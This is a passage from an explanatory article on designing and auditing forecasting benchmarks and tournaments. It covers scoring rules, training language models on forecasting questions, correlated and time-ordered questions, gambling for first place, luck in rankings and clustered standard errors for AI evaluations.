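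All five scores favour the same report, but they differ in how strongly they reward moving towards it. Under the last score, the incentive to correct a report of 0.1 is less than a thousandth of the incentive to correct a report of 0.5 that is wrong by the same amount. Only 27% of the training questions resolved Yes, so the right report was probably low for many of them, and this score did little to correct errors there. The main comparison used a single training run for each score, so the small difference between the Brier and logarithmic rewards is uncertain.

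Developers could also avoid the random outcome by scoring forecasts against a market price. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) did this with small models on 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions. Every sample then has the same fixed target, so dividing by the spread can't bias training towards Yes or No. But the model learns to imitate the market, including its mistakes.

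### Many questions about one event

Under a proper reward, honest reports score best on average across all possible outcomes, but a training set contains only the outcomes that occurred. Suppose it contains 20 similar questions, each with a 0.6 chance of Yes. If they are independent, about 12 resolve Yes, and the single probability that would have scored best across all 20 is the observed share of Yes outcomes, which is typically within about 0.11 of the true chance. If one election decides all 20 the same way, the observed share, and therefore the best-scoring report, is 0 or 1. Training on such questions can make a model overconfident even if the reward involves no division by the spread.

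Giving each of the 20 questions a weight of 1/20 wouldn't change that report, but it would limit how far one election could move the model's other forecasts. *Forecast-Dojo* partly equalizes the weights of its events. It asks about each event on several dates. Because asking daily would let long events dominate, it sets the number of dates to the square root of the number of available days, with a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 10. An event with 100 available days gets 10 forecasts and one with 25 gets 5, so the longer event counts twice as much instead of four times as much.

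Like a daily average, this schedule should use a question's planned closing date, not the day it actually closed. Otherwise, if a question closes after 16 days when the event happens and after 100 days when it doesn't, each early day has a 25% chance of being selected if the answer is Yes and a 10% chance if it is No.

Training on the same outcome at several dates can help, because the evidence changes between dates. *AlphaBet* trained one version of its model on one dated question per event and another on all 3,965 dated questions from the same events. The second had the better Brier score, 0.626 against 0.668. Its advantage was 0.072 on forecasts made more than two weeks before the end and 0.017 on those made within the last three days.

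Repeated questions that add no new evidence are easier to leave out. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* generated up to three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles and kept at most one per article. After further filters, 52,183 of roughly 745,000 questions remained. When the only questions removed were those that gave away their own answers, training took three times as much data and computing to reach the same performance as with the fully filtered set. A later version, *Curating the Future*, reports that training on the unfiltered questions made the model worse. These results support filtering as a whole, but they don't separate the benefit of keeping one question per article from that of the other filters.

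Two articles can also cover the same event. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) removed duplicate questions from a test set by grouping questions with similar wording and asking a language model to find the duplicates in each group. A later check of random pairs found no duplicates. Even so, 121 of the 1,499 questions were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza. One ceasefire could settle many of these even if no two are duplicates, so developers who remove duplicates may still need to weight by event.

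*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) instead proposes using linked questions to improve training. A model can earn rewards without proper reasoning more easily in forecasting than in other tasks, so the paper suggests also rewarding it for its answers to related questions. That should help most when the related questions have partly separate causes, because a model can earn every reward with one lucky guess if they all depend on the same event.

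### Order in time

Questions linked across time create another problem, because a model trained on the result of one event uses that result in later forecasts. Paleka and colleagues give the example of training on who will win an election and then on who will win the primaries. The election result reveals much about who won the primaries, so the model gets a high reward for remembering it and learns little about forecasting.

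Sorting the questions by date stops later events from revealing earlier ones. But the data the model has already seen then always includes events up to shortly before the one it has to predict, so it is trained only to make short-range forecasts. Paleka and colleagues would prefer a method that penalises memorising particular events, but they don't have one.

Turtel and colleagues (2025) showed the model each question once, in date order. They warn that repeating the questions causes severe overfitting because the model "learns the future", but they give no figures. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) also makes a single pass, with forecasts dated 7 to 90 days before the answer, and tests the model only on questions that resolve after all the training questions. *Future-as-Label* mixes short-range and long-range questions in each batch. This gives the model practice at longer ranges, but a forecast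 dated January about an event in June is still too easy if the model has already trained on what happened in March.

The split between training and test sets also needs to keep each event whole. *Forecast-Dojo* puts all the dates for an event on the same side and drops events that cross the boundary. Otherwise a model could train on the last forecast before an election and be tested on an earlier one.

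Some projects train on questions that are still open. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses a continuous stream of live questions and rewards the model when they resolve, which prevents answers from leaking but delays feedback. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) uses questions that resolve only after training has finished, with rewards based on a rubric. The model cannot look up the answers, but a rubric, unlike a proper score, doesn't guarantee that honest probabilities receive the highest expected reward. *FutureWorld* criticises a similar system, arguing that such rewards are only indirectly tied to forecasting well.

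## Testing a scoring scheme before it is used

Organisers can find most of these faults before anyone submits a forecast. They need the complete rules, some invented beliefs and a short program. Suppose a benchmark has 40 yes-or-no questions:

- 20 unrelated questions
- 10 questions that hinge on one election, such as whether a tax will rise
- 5 nested questions on whether a treaty will enter into force by the end of 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030 and 2031
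- 5 conditional questions about what will happen if the governing party wins the election

### Write down the whole rule

The audit starts with every step from report to prize, because any of them can distort the incentives. The organisers' draft has six:

1. Entrants submit one probability for each question by a common deadline.
2. Each report receives a Brier penalty.
3. The penalty on the 2027 treaty question counts double if the answer is Yes, to reward entrants who see it coming.
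4. The conditional questions drop out if the governing party loses.
5. The organisers add up each entrant's penalties and divide by the number of questions that counted, which is 40 if the party wins and 35 if it loses.
6. The entrant with the lowest average gets the whole prize.

The common deadline is a good idea because it stops entrants from reacting to the standings, although they can still gamble. MacKay describes a football tournament in which entrants forecast in rounds. MacKay was leading with a few games to go and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead.

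### Search for the best report

Suppose a forecaster gives the governing party a 0.5 chance of winning. Each election question has a 0.9 chance of resolving Yes if the party wins and a 0.1 chance if it loses, so the honest report on each is 0.5. The answers to these questions are independent given the election result. The treaty and the unrelated questions are independent of the election.

For each question, the program tries every report from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and finds the one with the lowest expected final average. It can handle each question separately because a report affects only its own question's term in the average. The table also gives each question's average weight after a Yes and after a No.

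| Question | Belief | Best report | Weight after Yes | Weight after No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.0268 | 0.0268 |
| Election | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.0254 | 0.0282 |
| Treaty by 2027 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.0536 | 0.0268 |
| Treaty by 2028 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.0268 | 0.0268 |
| Treaty by 2029, 2030, 2031 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.0268 | 0.0268 |
| Conditional, if the party wins | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |

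The double weight on the 2027 question causes the larger distortion, but the distortion on the election questions is harder to spot in the rules. Dividing by 35 instead of 40 makes every penalty count for more when the governing party loses, and most of the election questions resolve No in that case. Reporting 0.47 on all ten election questions lowers the expected average penalty by only about 0.0002, so few entrants would bother, but the organisers never meant to reward it.

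Weights can also depend on reports. To check for this, the program changes the report on one question and tests whether the best report on any other question changes. Under this draft, the best reports on the other questions stay the same.

### Draw the entailments

The treaty questions cover entry by each year from 2027 to 2031. Entry by one year implies entry by any later year, so the best reports should never fall from one year to the next. Here they fall from 0.46 for 2027 to 0.40 for 2028, so the draft rewards forecasters for calling entry by 2027 more likely than entry by 2028. This check would have missed the distortion on the election questions, which doesn't violate any implication between questions.

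The organisers can easily fix both faults by giving the 2027 question a weight of 1 whatever happens and always dividing by 40, with a score of zero for any question that drops out. When they run the search again, the best report equals the forecaster's belief on all 40 questions.

### Search again with the prize as the payoff

So far the search has assumed that forecasters want a low average penalty. Under this draft they are competing for a single prize, so the program should now look for the reports with the best chance of winning. That requires assumptions about the rivals:

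- There are 100 entrants, and the repaired score decides the winner.
- Each unrelated question is a fair coin toss. Each entrant independently believes either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability, and reports that belief.
- The election questions behave as described above. Honest entrants report 0.5 on all ten.
- Everyone gives the same reports on the treaty and conditional questions, which therefore don't affect the ranking.

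With these assumptions, the organisers can check their program against exact answers. An entrant's penalty on an unrelated question is 0.16 if the forecast favours the actual outcome and 0.36 if it favours the other one, so the organisers can calculate the chance of each total penalty from binomial probabilities. The figures below come from that calculation, and a simulation of 10,000 contests should agree with them to within about one percentage point.

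Suppose one entrant bets on the governing party while the other 99 are honest. Reporting 0.5 on the ten election questions gives this entrant a 1% chance of winning. The chance is 11% if the entrant reports 0.6, 36% at 0.8, and 34% at 1. Reporting 0.8 makes the entrant's expected total penalty 0.9 higher than an honest entrant's, but makes the chance of winning 36 times as high.

The next table shows how often a gambler wins when some report 0.8 on all ten questions and an equal number report 0.2.

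| Contest | One gambler on each side, 98 honest | Five on each side, 90 honest |
|---|---|---|
| Election questions with full weight | 72% | 91% |
| Same reports, but the ten questions are separate coin tosses | 6% | 15% |
| Election questions count as one question in total | 3% | 14% |
| Gamblers' share of the entrants | 2% | 10% |

With full weights, two gamblers win more often than the 98 honest entrants put together. Counting the election questions as one removes most of their advantage. Some of the rest comes from ties, because many honest entrants have identical totals and even a tiny gain on the election can put a gambler ahead of all of them.

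### Luck among honest forecasters

Without the gamblers, all 100 entrants are equally skilled and the winner is simply the luckiest. If a perfect forecaster replaces one of them and reports 0.5 on each of the 20 unrelated coin tosses, that forecaster's total penalty is always 5.0. Each rival's expected penalty is 5.2, and each has only a 25% chance of doing better than the perfect forecaster. But with 99 rivals, the perfect forecaster's chance of winning is less than one in a trillion, and the winner usually finishes with 4.2 or 4.0.

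Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, found a similar effect in a less artificial contest. The contest has 100 questions, ten at each of the true probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The 300 contestants have typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. On each question, a contestant with a typical error of 0.1 reports a probability that is, at random, either 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, but always between 0 and 1.

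In one-on-one comparisons, the more accurate contestant usually wins. A contestant with an error of 0.10 loses to one with an error of 0.05 about 77% of the time, and to a perfect forecaster 87% of the time. But the winner of the whole tournament is most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never win.

The best contestants give almost the same reports, so they get almost the same score, as if they were a single entrant. Less accurate contestants do worse on average, but their scores are more spread out, and with so many of them, a few will by luck make mostly errors that raise their scores.

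The paradox depends on some contestants being extremely accurate. When Aldous raised the range of errors to between 0.15 and 0.45, better forecasters were again more likely to win, though less so than most people would guess. The model also assumes that contestants make independent errors, but in practice they read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, which would leave fewer chances for a lucky outlier. The simulation shows that honest reporting and a proper score are not enough to make the best forecaster likely to win, but given these limits it doesn't show that real winners are mediocre.

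MacKay gives a way to judge how large a lead has to be to distinguish skill from luck. On a coin toss, a forecaster who is wrong by ten percentage points expects a Brier penalty only 0.01 higher than a perfect forecaster's, but the penalty varies by 0.10 in either direction by chance. Averaging over 100 questions reduces this variation to 0.01, so the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of finishing ahead. With 400 questions, the chance is about 2%.

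To compare two real forecasters, let δ be the typical difference between their reports and N the number of independent questions. The standard deviation of the difference between their average scores is at most about

δ / √N.

If two forecasters' reports typically differ by 0.1, a lead over 100 questions should exceed 0.02, or two standard deviations, before anyone treats it as evidence of skill. For 40 independent questions, the threshold is about 0.032. MacKay won the department's 64-match 2010 World Cup tournament by 0.002 and attributes the win to luck.

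### Recompute the ranking under other weights

The remaining checks need results, which the organisers can invent before the contest and replace with real ones afterwards. Suppose the governing party wins and all ten election questions resolve Yes. Two AI systems, Ash and Birch, reported 0.8 and 0.5 respectively on each of them. Ash's total penalty on these questions is 2.1 lower than Birch's. Birch's penalty is lower than Ash's by 0.4 on the unrelated questions, 0.1 on the treaty and 0.1 on the conditional questions.

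| Weights | Combined weight of the election questions | Ash's lead in total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Every question counts fully | 10 | 1.50 |
| Metaculus formula for each linked group | 3.1 | 0.17 |
| Each linked group counts as one question | 1 | −0.23 |
| Only the election group counts as one question | 1 | −0.39 |
| Election questions left out | 0 | −0.60 |

If the other questions keep full weight, Ash leads only when the election questions' combined weight exceeds about 2.9. Metaculus ran a similar check on its spring 2026 ranking, which barely changed. In this example the winner depends on the weights, so the organisers should publish the results under alternative weights alongside the official result.

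### Resample blocks, not questions

Organisers often estimate the uncertainty in a lead with a *bootstrap*. They draw 40 questions at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, recalculate the lead, and do this thousands of times. This treats the questions as independent, so if some are linked, organisers should draw whole blocks of linked questions instead.

The benchmark has 22 blocks. Each unrelated question is its own block, and the five treaty questions form another. The election and conditional questions form a block of 15, because the election result determines whether the conditional questions count. Some links are harder to see. For example, Paleka and colleagues point out that an event like the COVID-19 pandemic would affect almost every question about the real world.

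To repeat the calculation, suppose Ash's penalty is 0.05 lower than Birch's on 6 of the unrelated questions and 0.05 higher on the other 14. Suppose also that Ash's penalty is 0.02 higher on each treaty and conditional question and 0.21 lower on each election question. With full weights, Ash's average penalty is 0.0375 lower than Birch's.

| Method | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval | Resamples in which Ash leads |
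|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 0.017 | 0.005 to 0.070 | 99% |
| Whole blocks | 0.038 | −0.036 to 0.111 | 64% |

The standard errors come from formulas in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). For blocks, the method subtracts the average lead from the lead on each question and adds up the results within each block. It then squares each block's sum, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions. If the questions within blocks are unrelated, this gives about the same answer as the ordinary formula.

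Even the block result favours Ash too much. Ash leads in 64% of the resamples because 64% of them include the election block at least once in their 22 random draws. No resample contains an election that the governing party lost. If it had lost and all ten questions had resolved No, Ash would have finished 4.4 points behind Birch. Organisers should therefore also recalculate the scores for the outcome that didn't happen, which is possible whenever a single event decides a block.

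### Current guidance for AI evaluations

Miller, of Anthropic, recommends block-based errors, usually called *clustered standard errors*, whenever questions come in related groups. The clustered error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger than the ordinary one on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller also recommends publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions, and comparing two systems by their differences on each question, as in the calculation for Ash and Birch.

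Clustering doesn't always change the conclusion. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written research ideas, resampling groups of comparisons that shared the same background literature widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), resampling the 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU instead of its individual questions raised the standard error for the top-ranked model by only about 3%.

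Accounting for clustering can even make a leaderboard look more decisive. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark whose tasks come from several software projects. Thirteen models shared the top tier when it resampled single tasks, but only four did when it treated each project as a block. This could happen if a model's gains and losses against its rivals offset each other within projects, or if there are too few projects for a reliable estimate.

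The second possibility is a known weakness. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small benchmarks with grouped questions and found that both ordinary and clustered intervals were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate was reliable at every size they tried. That model assumes right-or-wrong answers, so organisers who use Brier scores would have to adapt it. With 22 blocks, one far larger than the rest, the interval for Ash's lead is only a rough guide.

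*Mixed-effects models*, which estimate how much scores vary between and within groups, are another option. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that a simple version can reproduce the clustered error. However, that version assumes that questions are equally correlated in every group, which is a poor fit for a benchmark with one group of tightly linked election questions and several looser groups. Organisers who would rather not write their own code can use *evalci* (2026), a Python library that resamples whole clusters.

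The US standards agency NIST issued guidance in February 2026 that asks evaluators to state what their error bars measure. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes a system's performance on the questions in a benchmark from its performance on the wider set of similar questions they represent. Under full weights, Ash certainly did better on these 40 questions. We can be much less certain that it would do better on another 40 with a different election, which is the comparison that measures forecasting skill.

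### Signs in published results

Readers can look for the same faults in a contest that has already finished, even if nobody audited it.

Extreme winning forecasts suggest that entrants were playing for first place. They are most suspicious when all of a winner's forecasts on linked questions fit one result of a shared event, as with the bet on a Russian invasion that won the 2022 Astral Codex Ten contest. If others were gambling too, entrants near the bottom should have made the opposite bet. Confidence alone is weak evidence of gambling, since the winner may have known more than everyone else. Gambling can also be much cruder, as it was after MacKay's department switched to the logarithmic score. Some players put all their probability on one outcome near the end and finished with a score of minus infinity.

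If winners don't repeat their success, luck probably played a large part. Five of the top 15 entrants from 2022 returned the following year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), they finished on average at the 88th percentile, or about 395th place. *Who Predicted 2023?* concludes that most winners have roughly 90th-percentile skill and owe the rest of their success to luck. But five people who chose to return are a small sample, and a few forecasters do keep placing near the top. Peter Wildeford came 20th in 2022, 65th in the main 2023 contest and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*, first out of 2,975 in a later contest.

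Readers can check whether a ranking depends on one event by leaving out each block in turn and seeing whether the leader changes. They can also check whether entrants who did well on a question did well overall. Astral Codex Ten calculated this correlation for every question in the 2023 contest. It is negative when better forecasters did worse on a question, which usually means that something unlikely happened. Bitcoin ending the year above $30,000 was one of the biggest surprises. Better forecasters were more likely to expect its price to rise, but less likely to expect it to rise that far.

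A contest with several linked questions about Bitcoin could therefore have put worse forecasters at the top of the ranking. Lerch and colleagues describe a study by Denrell and Fang that found this pattern in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists, where those who did best on extreme outcomes tended to have worse records overall.
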